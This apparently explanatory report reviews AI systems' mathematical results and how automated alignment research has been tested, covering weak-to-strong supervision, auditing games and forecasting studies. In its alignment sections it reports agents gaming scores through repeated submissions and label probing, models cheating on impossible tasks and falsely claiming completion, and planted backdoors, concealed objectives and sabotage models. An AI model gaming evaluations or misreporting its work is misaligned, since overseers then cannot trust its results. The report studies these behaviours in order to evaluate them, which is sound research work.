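FrontierMath Erdős is the benchmark of 68 open conjectures, of which GPT-6 Astra resolved two. A system must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, and a program called Comparator checks that it has proved exactly the required statement, so referees don't need to check the proofs. To make success meaningful, Adamczewski and Bloom chose conjectures whose solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each attempt could cost up to $300 and last up to 72 hours. The systems had no internet access, but they could search 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier.

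One of the two conjectures that GPT-6 Astra resolved concerns the sums of pairs of numbers from a set. The set {1, 2, 3}, for example, gives the sums 3, 4 and 5, whose prime factors are 2, 3 and 5. Paul Erdős and Paul Turán showed in 1934 that for a set of *n* numbers, the number of different primes dividing these sums grows at least as fast as log *n*. Erdős later asked whether it must grow faster. GPT-6 Astra proved that it does, growing at least as fast as √*n*. The successful attempt cost $247.

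In attempts with varying budgets, GPT-6 Astra proved the same conjecture three more times. Adamczewski and Bloom's first impression is that the four proofs contain three distinct arguments, each giving a different growth rate. This is some evidence against recall, because a model reciting a stored proof would more likely give the same argument each time.

The further attempts resolved three more conjectures, for a total of five out of 68. One was the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962, which says that a network with enough links must contain every branching pattern of a given size. Adamczewski and Bloom call the proof "surprisingly short and elegant". All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run.

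Partial progress on a problem gets no credit in Lean and is hard for people to grade. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) had several evaluators review attempts at open problems. The most lenient evaluator rated 90% of one model's unsolved attempts as substantial progress, and the strictest rated 56%.

### Why famous problems are hard to copy

Many of the obscure Erdős problems that AI systems solved already had forgotten solutions. A famous open problem is much less likely to have one, because so many specialists have looked for an answer. If a published solution existed and each specialist working on the problem had a 5% chance of finding it, one specialist would miss it 95% of the time, but 100 specialists working independently would all miss it only 0.6% of the time (0.95^100). An AI system that can only retrieve existing solutions therefore has almost no chance of solving a famous open problem,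 so a correct proof is strong evidence of discovery.

The calculation applies only to complete solutions. Specialists can all overlook a useful method from another field, and Adamczewski and Bloom caution that even a famously hard problem may need only a small change to known techniques. The result would still be new, but finding it may take less originality than the problem's reputation suggests.

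The best-known example is the Riemann hypothesis of 1859, which states that all zeros of the zeta function, a formula that encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line, apart from a well-understood set. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's model Claude and released the proof on 20 November 2026. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes the proof in detail. It was about 17 million lines of Lean code, with no accompanying paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

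The Lean community certified the proof the next day. Two independent programs confirmed that the theorem matched the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof. The statement was already in Mathlib, so Alpöge and Claude could not have made the problem easier by rewording it.

A correct proof might have existed in private. Alessandro Masullo had written a 940-page draft proof without AI, and another mathematician had been reading it for months. Ravi Vakil of Stanford University posted the draft on the same day as Alpöge's announcement, and within hours readers using AI models reported errors in it. There is no sign that Claude had seen the draft, and an incorrect proof could not have supplied the correct one.

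On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a solution to the invariant subspace problem, signed by Claude. The problem, which mathematicians had worked on for decades, asks whether every operation of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space must keep some smaller part of the space within itself, as a rotation of ordinary space keeps its axis in place. Claude proved in five pages that the answer is no, by constructing an operation that keeps no such part within itself. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and a formal version passed computer checks.

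Claude also answered a historical question about cryptography. Widely used US encryption standards rely on curves generated from "seed" numbers that the National Security Agency (NSA) supplied without explanation, and some people suspected a hidden weakness. In *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), Anthropic announced that Claude had traced the seeds to an ordinary random number generator started from a computer's clock. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer who had offered a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result.

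This was strictly a rediscovery, since somebody at the NSA presumably once knew where the seeds came from. But the unclaimed bounty suggests that the answer was not in print, and human searchers had been working from a recollection that the seeds came from a joke phrase. Anyone can check the answer by running the generator and comparing the numbers, which are too long to match by luck.

### How much of the work was human?

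The famous results are strong evidence of a discovery, but weaker evidence of what the AI system did alone. According to Torres's summary, Quanta Magazine contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with OpenAI's October 2026 results, most of which came from a single prompt. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as saying "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". This suggests that the human share of the work fell over time, but it does not show who supplied the decisive ideas.

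Mathematicians had tried to prove the hypothesis without AI for more than 160 years, which suggests that Claude's contribution was essential. It is less clear whether Alpöge's was essential, because nobody has reported giving Claude the same problem and the same computing time without an expert. If neither could have found the proof alone, their contributions could not be divided into percentages. A full record of the prompts and replies would still show which ideas Alpöge suggested and which directions Claude abandoned on Alpöge's advice.

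First Proof and FrontierMath Erdős largely avoid this problem because their organisers run the systems without human help, but their problems are mostly less important. A person also still chooses each problem and states it precisely, which can be the harder part. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that finding the statement of a crucial lemma is often much harder than proving it. The First Proof organisers say they have no concrete proposal for testing whether an AI system can pose interesting conjectures or create useful definitions.

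Famous successes also don't show how often a system succeeds. To measure this, *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) tests models on conjectures sampled at random from recent papers.

### Would the same ability appear in other sciences?

An AI system can check a formal proof as many times as it needs to while it works, and each check takes little compute. GPT-6 Astra could spend 16 hours on one Erdős conjecture, discarding arguments that failed. A system looking for a drug depends on slow, expensive experiments. Success at proving theorems is therefore limited evidence of how well AI will do in fields where it can test only a few guesses and must wait for the results.

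Even within mathematics, AI ability varies by task. The same models that solved research problems in June also invented citations and skipped the hardest steps, calling them "standard arguments". Proof-checking software rejects such a gap in a formal proof, but in biology a confident interpretation with a missing step can look much like a sound one.

The mathematical results refute the general objection that AI systems can only repeat what people have already found. Evaluators should therefore raise their estimate of the chance that a system can make discoveries. But the results don't show where a particular answer came from. A model that had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis could still name veltrosin because the hospital team's paper was in its training data.

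## How has automated alignment research been tested?

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems behave as intended. Some develop training methods, for example to stop a model agreeing with users who are wrong. Others look for problems in finished models by questioning them or examining their internal computations. Researchers also study how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves, and must judge whether all the evidence about a model shows that it is safe.

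AI agents already do much of the hands-on work in AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent work for every workday of human work. Agents mostly wrote code, monitored training runs and fixed technical problems. High-level planning was a tiny share of their output, and people still set priorities and judged which results to pursue. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. These figures cover all of OpenAI's research, not just alignment.

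Evaluators who test AI systems on alignment research have taken their ground truth from four main places:

| Task | Where the correct answer comes from | What the system might copy |
|---|---|---|
| Improve a measured score | Labels or test questions that the evaluator withholds | Published methods, or public copies of the test data |
| Find a planted problem | The researchers who planted it | A published description of the problem |
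| Replicate a paper | The paper | The method and the result, which the evaluator supplies |
| Forecast an experiment | An experiment that somebody has already run | The published result |

### A weak teacher and a strong student

If AI systems become more capable than people, human supervisors will sometimes give them wrong feedback. Researchers study this problem using weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model stands in for the human supervisor. The weak model labels a set of examples, making many mistakes, and researchers then train a stronger model on those labels. A good training method makes the strong model more accurate than the weak one.

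Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave this problem to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. The weak model had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong one 4 billion. In the main task, the models had to pick the better of two chat replies. The agents' score was the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (accuracy with the new method − weak model's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − weak model's accuracy)

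Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would be right 80% of the time if it learned from correct labels. A method that gets the strong model to 75% using only the weak model's labels has a PGR of 0.75.

For a human baseline, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers only tuned existing methods, while the agents could try anything and submit as many sets of predictions for scoring as they liked.

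Some agents abused the scoring. They could not see the correct labels, but an agent that submits the same predictions twice with one answer changed can tell from the scores which answer is right. Agents did this for the five examples they were least sure about. Others trained the same method from many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best. On a set of maths problems, an agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct and ignored the weak teacher. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Limiting submissions prevented them only when the limit was very strict, at about ten submissions in hundreds of hours. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) says the team detected and disqualified such entries.

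Even honest agents had scored many attempts on the same test data, so their results on new data are more informative. The researchers applied two of the agents' methods to maths and coding tasks, changing only their settings. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, the latter still twice the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 on maths but made the coding results worse.

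The researchers also tried one of the agents' methods when training a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4. It improved the score by half a point, which could easily be chance. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method in its summary, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had reached 0.78 on the chat task. The trial therefore doesn't show how the method that reached 0.97 would have performed.

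The chat data came from public datasets, so Claude could have seen some of the correct labels in training, though the researchers say that memorisation alone could not solve the task. The agents also worked partly with known techniques. One method, which scored 0.93, combined an existing way of finding signs of truth and falsehood inside a model with an old way of improving a model through random changes. The result is good evidence that agents can search for methods that raise a score. Somebody would need to do a prior-art search before calling any of the methods a discovery.

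### Ten alignment failures and a hidden benchmark

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) was a follow-up study with stronger safeguards. It covered ten kinds of model misbehavior, including deception, leaking private information and sycophancy, which is giving in to a user's mistaken belief. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a training method that improved a small open model's scores on three to five public benchmarks.

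Each benchmark score was the fraction of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result that training closed. The combined score was the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if any of them is zero, so an agent could not make up for ignoring one benchmark by doing well on the others.

The agents knew the names of these benchmarks but could not see the test questions, and one more benchmark was completely hidden from them. Another model read each program before it ran and rejected any that used benchmark data. These measures limited what the agents could access during the test, but Opus 4.8 may still have learned about the public benchmarks in training.

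For all ten failures, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They reduced the misbehaviour in almost all comparisons using Petri, a tool in which an AI system holds long conversations with a model to provoke bad behaviour.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers never saw how their ideas performed and could not revise them, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. If 150 equally good methods had noisy scores, the highest score would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average by chance. For similar reasons, Chen and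 colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison.

The agents in the study mostly took known approaches from the literature and searched for versions that scored well. Each run began with four agents surveying the literature. Of the methods for sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on a published technique. Of those for power seeking, 95% trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers, which is also standard. When the researchers removed the literature survey from a run on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, though they ran each version only once.

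Human researchers often work this way too. A language model that rated novelty gave the human ideas 36 for sycophancy and 41 for power seeking, and gave the agents' winning methods 39 and 42. When the researchers accepted only methods that the model rated as novel, the winning methods scored 64 and 66 for novelty and did at least as well on the benchmarks as the earlier winners. In the Petri conversations, the more novel method did much better than the earlier winner on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

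The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard.

In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% for alignment, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. But the agent had spent 60 hours improving that same Petri-based score, so the 65% did not come from a hidden test. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* adds that nobody tested whether such improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

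A score can also distract agents from the research. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects at Arcadia Impact, each with four to six Claude agents. In one, the agents had to collect evidence for a blog post, which a language model graded. After about 150 submissions the post had barely changed, because the agents kept resubmitting it to get a higher grade by chance.

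In another project, the agents had to give a model a backdoor (a hidden response to a trigger) that would survive further training. They reached the maximum score almost immediately, so they made up harder tests and found a method that passed them. The researchers considered this by far the most successful of the three projects, and a second run went similarly.

### Finding a problem that somebody planted

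In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden problem, and other people try to find out what it is. The first team already knows the answer, so a successful audit is a rediscovery, like most correct predictions in CASP. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model the objective of exploiting flaws in how its training scored its answers, and trained it to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found it.

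Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that played the same game. The agent could talk to the model, search its training data and examine its internal computations. It found the objective in 13% of attempts, or 42% when another layer of the system combined the findings of many agents working in parallel. Four teams are too few to show whether people do better than the agent, because three successes out of four is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 99%.

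The agent's results may be somewhat inflated because its developers improved it using the same game they tested it on. They took steps to avoid tailoring it to the answer, but acknowledge the problem. The game is also less useful for testing newer models, because the paper that reveals the hidden objective has been public since 2025 and could be in their training data.

AuditBench has more variety. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each one in two ways, by training either on conversations that show the behaviour or on documents that describe it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which made 56 models.

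An agent running on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, which counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool. That tool gave the model the beginnings of many different texts to continue outside the usual chat format, where the model was less likely to withhold information.

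Results depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. With the same tool, the agent succeeded 86.6% of the time on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing. On models trained on conversations and given the stronger training, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which kind of model more closely resembles one that develops a hidden problem on its own. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that deliberately planted behaviours may be easier to find.

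AuditBench allows an agent ten guesses, and its list of 14 behaviours is now public. An agent that had memorised the list could name ten of them without asking the model anything and would succeed 71% of the time (10/14), which is better than the best tool. Future tests will need secret behaviours, and evaluators should also report how well an agent does if it guesses without talking to the model.

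Every model in AuditBench has a planted problem, so the success rate doesn't measure how often an agent would raise a false alarm about a sound model. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included sound models in its test. A person working with an auditing agent correctly identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and raised no alarm about two sound ones. Coin tosses would get all five right about 3% of the time. However, the sabotaging models had not been trained to hide what they did.

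Auditing agents have also found things that nobody planted. Before Anthropic released Claude 4, one of its agents found that the model's conversations could drift into a "spiritual bliss" state. Such a finding is closer to a discovery. People can check it by reading the conversations, but without a planted answer they cannot tell what the agent missed.

### Replicating a published paper

PaperBench, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, tests whether an agent can write code that reproduces the results of a machine-learning paper. The Decoder's *AI struggles to match human researchers in paper replication test* reports that each agent had 12 hours. A person needs dozens of hours to grade one attempt, so a language model does the grading. It matched human judgement with 83% accuracy and cost about $66 per paper.

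The best agent in the original test averaged 21.0%. On three of the papers, researchers with doctoral training in machine learning reached 41.4% after 48 hours. LLM Stats' *PaperBench* page lists one newer score, 63.5% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. That score may come from a simpler version of the benchmark that grades the code without running it, so it may not be directly comparable with the other two. In 2025, OpenAI's o1 scored 43.4% on the simpler version, when no model scored above 26.0% on the full one.

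The agent in this test is given both the method and the result. A high score shows that it can carry out research somebody else designed, which is useful for checking published alignment work, but is not evidence that it can make discoveries. *FIRE-Bench* is more demanding because it withholds the design and the conclusion.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, suggest a test that would be harder to pass by copying. An evaluator would give an agent the notes, meeting records and code from the early part of a completed project, then compare how well the agent and human researchers continue the work. They also propose related tests that use problems researchers solved after the model's training cutoff. If the project was finished after the cutoff and was unpublished, the agent couldn't remember or look up the outcome, though the early notes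 might hint at it.

### Predicting which idea will work

Experiments on AI models can be expensive, so a system that could predict their results would save researchers time and money. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si et al., 2025) tests such a system. The system reads a research goal, such as getting past a model's safety training, and descriptions of two methods, then predicts which method did better on most of the benchmarks.

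One study tested whether GPT-4.1 could pick the better of two methods. The test used 1,585 pairs from conference papers, and at least one method in each pair came out after 1 June 2024, the model's training cutoff. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search only papers from before the cutoff. The fine-tuned model picked the better method 77% of the time, compared with about 52% without fine-tuning.

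The date limits kept the published results from the model, but the wording of the questions could still have revealed some of them. A language model wrote the descriptions after reading the papers, and its phrasing might hint at the results even though it was told to leave them out. Authors also usually report that their own method won, so a system might learn to recognise the authors' method. Wen and colleagues found little sign of this. The system was about equally accurate whether the newer or the older method had won, and adding a famous laboratory's name to the losing method did not lead the system to choose that method.

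The system also judged 21 of 33 pairs correctly (63.6%) in a test drawn from a study whose ideas and results had never been online. That is too few pairs to show much. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, and a system with a true accuracy of 77% would do that badly or worse about 6% of the time.

On 45 of the published pairs, the system was right on 29 (64.4%), and the majority vote of five human experts was right on 22 (48.9%). Each expert spent about nine minutes on a pair, so the result is weak evidence of how well a researcher would judge an idea after studying it for a week. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) also found that fine-tuning helped small models match or outperform leading general-purpose ones.

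*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) tested how well Claude Opus 5 could predict how much a change to an AI system would improve it, a harder kind of forecast. The test used 2,653 records of real experiments from nine setups, such as training a small language model or teaching a larger one to write code. The score measures how well the predicted order of the changes, from most to least helpful, matched the real order, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

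The table compares Opus 5 with a simple program that averages the results of the most similar earlier experiments. Each row gives averages over five setups.

| Earlier results available | Opus 5 without them | Opus 5 with them | Look-up program |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the same setup | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Only from other setups | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.36 |

When given the earlier results, Opus 5 did much better than it would have by only copying them, especially when it had to apply results from one setup to another. One proposed change was a variant of Muon, a rule for updating a model's weights. The look-up program predicted an improvement because similar changes had helped elsewhere. But this setup already used Muon, and the variant made the model worse by 0.036 on the study's measure of error. Without seeing any earlier results, Opus 5 had predicted that the model would get worse by 0.035.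 It may have learned about Muon from published work, but it still had to take into account that the setup already used it.

Better forecasts also improved an automated search. When the system could choose only 24 experiments to run, giving it earlier results from the same setup raised the best improvement it found by 15.8%, and results from other setups raised it by 11.6%. The experiments measured prediction error, speed, and skill at maths and coding, but not whether a model was honest or safe.

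## When would success on known results justify trusting AI alignment research?

Alignment researchers hope that AI systems will answer questions nobody has answered yet, such as whether a model will stay honest once it is more capable than its supervisors. Most tests of such systems use questions with known answers. To trust the new answers on the strength of those tests, a developer needs an argument like this:

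1. The system does well on alignment questions with known answers.
2. The new questions are similar in kind to the known ones.
3. The system tries as hard on the new questions and reports its results as honestly.
4. So its answers to the new questions deserve about as much trust.

Evaluators can largely establish that a system does well on known questions by testing it on ones whose answers are unreleased, so that it cannot retrieve them. It is much harder to show that new questions are similar to the known ones, or that the system treats both the same way.

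### Checkable questions are not a random sample

Suppose a system answers 100 questions for a safety review. The evaluators can check only 50 of the answers, and 45 of those (90%) are right. The other 50 could all be wrong or all be right, so the system's overall accuracy could be anywhere from 45% to 95%.

A score of 90% on the 50 questions would tell us about the unchecked questions too if the evaluators had chosen the 50 at random. The 95% confidence interval for the system's overall accuracy would then run from 78% to 97%. But in practice evaluators check the questions that have a quick, measurable answer. Developers also train models heavily on such tasks, so the system is probably better at the questions evaluators can check than at the others.

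Hospitals had a similar problem with a sepsis prediction tool from the software company Epic. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the tool looked accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

Claude Opus 4.8 has done very well on one kind of alignment research task and badly on another. Agents running on it beat human researchers' ideas for fixing seven kinds of model misbehaviour. Chen and colleagues chose that task partly because they could judge fixes using benchmarks set in advance rather than open-ended human judgement. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the same model two questions with no such benchmark.

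Each question came from a conference submission that was not yet public. One paper, with authors at the UK government's AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was about detecting when a model's inputs no longer resemble its training data. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use for each question, and money for computing. The papers' authors then graded the results as if reviewing them for the conference. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

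The original authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had read the literature, run hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical fault by themselves. They had also started from hypotheses much like the original authors', but they dropped these after small, weak experiments and presented the failures as findings. In the second project, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap".

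Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written them. A repeat of one project with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways. Beforehand, 12 of the study's collaborators had put the chance of at least a weak acceptance at a median of 30%. Nine of the 11 who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve. This did not happen, so even people who study AI agents closely had misjudged which research skills the agents would have.

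*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. The open-ended results it cites come from the shadow evaluations, which all three co-wrote. Those results support the existence of a gap in mid-2026 but do not show that it is growing. The team plans to repeat the evaluations regularly with newer models, which could show whether the gap is growing.

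*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested another skill that is hard to check: judging which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. The ground truth was the preference of experienced researchers. On the benchmark's 92 pairs, other researchers agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of agents. Each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so the ranking of the models is unreliable. The gap between people and models may also close soon, since Fable 5 reached 69% on 74 pairs of proposals that addressed different questions.

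The ground truth in this test is weak. Before the researchers discussed the proposals, their estimated agreement was only 53%. Baig and colleagues raised the figure by having them discuss their disagreements, then keeping only confident preferences with a clear difference in score. This makes the benchmark more reliable but leaves out proposals that divide experts.

### Measurements, experiments and arguments

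In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" work, they check whether a score has improved. In "normal science", they ask whether an experiment was sound, whether a hypothesis fits the data and what it predicts. In "conceptual research", they have no experiment or formal proof to rely on, so they can only think and argue about the work.

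Much alignment research is normal science in this sense. For example, researchers have found by experiment that penalising a model for stating bad intentions in its written reasoning can hide its cheating without stopping it. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating such work, because people have a good record of evaluating experimental science. Alignment researchers also have an advantage over biologists, since they can look inside a model and rerun experiments at computer speed.

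Carlsmith worries more about conceptual work, which includes identifying how an AI system could become dangerous and combining the evidence about a model into an argument that it is safe. Whether work is conceptual depends on how people can check it rather than on how much insight it takes. Einstein's theory of relativity would not count, because physicists could test its predictions. Philosophy is conceptual in this sense, and philosophers still disagree about many of its oldest questions.

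If evaluators cannot judge conceptual work well, an AI system may tell them what they already believe, exploit a flaw in the evaluation, or produce work they do not know how to interpret. Carlsmith thinks all this can happen even if the system has no hidden aim.

Tests of automated alignment research have mostly used scores and experiments, so they support trust mainly in work of those kinds. Anthropic similarly limits its claim to "outcome-gradable problems", on which it says automated research is already practical. But experimental and conceptual work overlap. Researchers had to judge the experiments proposed in *TASTE* before anyone had run one. Bowkis and colleagues point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that even an automated search for bad behaviour involves judgements about what to look for and how to interpret a conversation.

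### Effort and honesty when nobody can check

Chen and colleagues found cheating in only 2.4% of their agents' attempts, but models cheat far more on tasks they cannot do. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely said it had completed such a task in 29% of samples. An open alignment question may also be impossible to answer with available methods, and evaluators would have no test to expose a made-up answer.

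Developers train models partly on human approval, which can make the remaining errors harder to see because it discourages the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. A report that convinces reviewers is therefore weaker evidence when it comes from a model trained to convince them. Carlsmith makes a related point about a detective who believes a detailed alibi partly because the suspect could hardly have invented it. That reasoning would fail if the suspect were a superintelligence, which could invent the details.

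Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating in the shadow evaluations, and the agents gave up attractive claims when the data went against them. But an honest report can still be based on too little work, and both agents stopped early. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five, and both left more than half of their model budget unspent.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* leaves this problem for separate treatment because it could make behavioural tests very misleading.

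### Is it enough that people can check the work?

Carlsmith argues that researchers may have to check an AI system's work more thoroughly than a colleague's, because they usually have good reason to think a colleague is honestly trying to get it right and may have less reason to think so about an AI system. This is a reply to a version of the common view that alignment research, like a formal proof, is easier to check than to produce. According to this version, if human researchers could solve the alignment problem by themselves, they must be able to recognise a solution, so they should also recognise one that an AI system wrote.

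The shadow evaluations give this view some support. AI reviewers found many of the flaws that human experts later raised, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds of revision. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts. The criticism also did not fix the research, because the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and kept the same approach.

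The timing of the check also matters. In *TASTE*, judging a proposal before any experiment was hard for people and harder for models. Judging an experiment afterwards is easier if the reviewer has the code and logs, but the experiment may measure only a stand-in for what matters. Anthropic says evaluations like Petri, the tool that provokes bad behaviour in long conversations, "are only proxies for real-world misalignment".

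Defenders of AI research can fairly reply that human research has the same limits, and that AI research shouldn't have to meet a standard of certainty that human research has never met. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, as Bowkis and colleagues note, though nobody had good evidence for it. Human reviewing is unreliable too. When a leading AI conference had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted ones, according to Kirgis and colleagues.

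Bowkis and colleagues accept that people make such errors, but expect them to be harder to detect in AI research, partly because copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors were independent, the chance that all ten are wrong would be about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same assumption about how models work, and that assumption has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong may be 10%. Ten copies of one model probably share more assumptions than ten human laboratories do.

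An error in alignment research can also do more harm than one in physics. Physicists eventually abandoned the aether after further experiments, and the delay harmed nobody. A developer who wrongly concludes that a model is safe may release it before anyone finds the mistake. So if AI systems make no more errors than people, that is a good reason to use their research, but it does not show that the research is strong enough evidence to justify releasing a potentially dangerous model.

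### What a CASP for alignment could look like

An alignment contest could combine several kinds of blind test, most of which researchers have already tried on a small scale.

| What entrants would do | Who would supply the answer | Closest trial so far |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the results of unpublished experiments | Laboratories that have finished the experiments | Wen and colleagues' test on 33 unpublished pairs of ideas |
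| Find a model's hidden problem, or report that it has none | Organisers who trained the models | Treutlein and colleagues' audit of three saboteurs and two sound models |
| Answer an open-ended research question | Authors of an unpublished paper, as graders | Kirgis and colleagues' shadow evaluations |
| Register a new claim before anyone tests it | Outside laboratories that run the experiment | CACHE, in drug discovery |

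For the predictions, entrants should give probabilities, because a safety decision depends on how likely a conclusion is to be wrong. Organisers could use the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. An entrant that always answers 80% and is right 80% of the time averages 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. If it is right only 60% of the time, it averages 0.28, which is worse than always answering 50%. The organisers should publish the scores of human researchers and a simple look-up program alongside the entrants' scores.

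Bowkis and colleagues propose testing whether agents can predict linked events. For example, an entrant might give each of three experiments a 70% chance of success. If the results are independent, the chance that all three succeed is 34%, but if one shared cause decides them all, it is 70%. Also asking for the joint probability would show whether the entrant makes the mistake in the ten-paper example.

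The audits could test human reviewers as well as AI systems. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that one team use an AI system to hide errors in a set of research papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them. Carlsmith suggests planting subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, which would extend the test to conceptual work.

Registered claims would come closest to testing discovery. An AI system would state a new claim, the measurement it expects and the result that would count as failure. The organisers would choose which claims to test by lottery, so that developers could not pick the promising ones. If outside laboratories tested 59 claims and all held up, the organisers could be fairly confident that fewer than 5% of the system's claims in that pool were wrong, because a 5% error rate would produce 59 successes in a row only about one time in twenty. This would give the fair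 sample that existing tests lack, but only of claims that an experiment can settle.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a similar effort across the whole field, in which researchers routinely try to break one another's safety results and independent audits earn at least as much reward as original discoveries. A second laboratory checking AI research should use a different model and write its own code where it can, because otherwise it may repeat the first laboratory's mistakes.

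Carlsmith proposes testing methods of supervision on recent results, in a field such as string theory, that an AI system has never seen. Physicists from other specialities, who cannot judge such work directly, would try to reach the same results with the system's help. If a method of supervision worked there, it might also help people judge alignment research that they cannot follow unaided. Bowkis and colleagues suggest similar experiments in which non-experts supervise work that an expert can check.

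Alignment researchers often finish a paper months before they release it, so a contest would have a steady supply of unpublished answers. Grading takes the most effort. Experts need days to review one open-ended project, which is why Kirgis and colleagues could study only two. Keeping the answers secret may also be difficult, because AI companies hold many of the relevant results and use their own models to produce them. Logs of that work could end up in a later entrant's training data.

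### Questions that no blind test reaches

A blind test needs someone who knows the answer or can find it safely. For some of the most important alignment questions, there is no such person. To find out whether a very capable model would seize power if it had the chance, researchers would have to give it the chance. Instead they use substitutes, such as weaker models and staged scenarios, and then have to judge how far the results apply to the real case. A blind test can check predictions about the substitutes, but it can't confirm that the results carry over.

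The same difficulty affects honesty. If existing honesty tests don't measure honesty well, correctly predicting all their results is no evidence that a system can tell an honest model from a deceptive one. A contest also can't show that researchers have thought of every way a model could be dangerous, because its organisers can only plant problems they have imagined.

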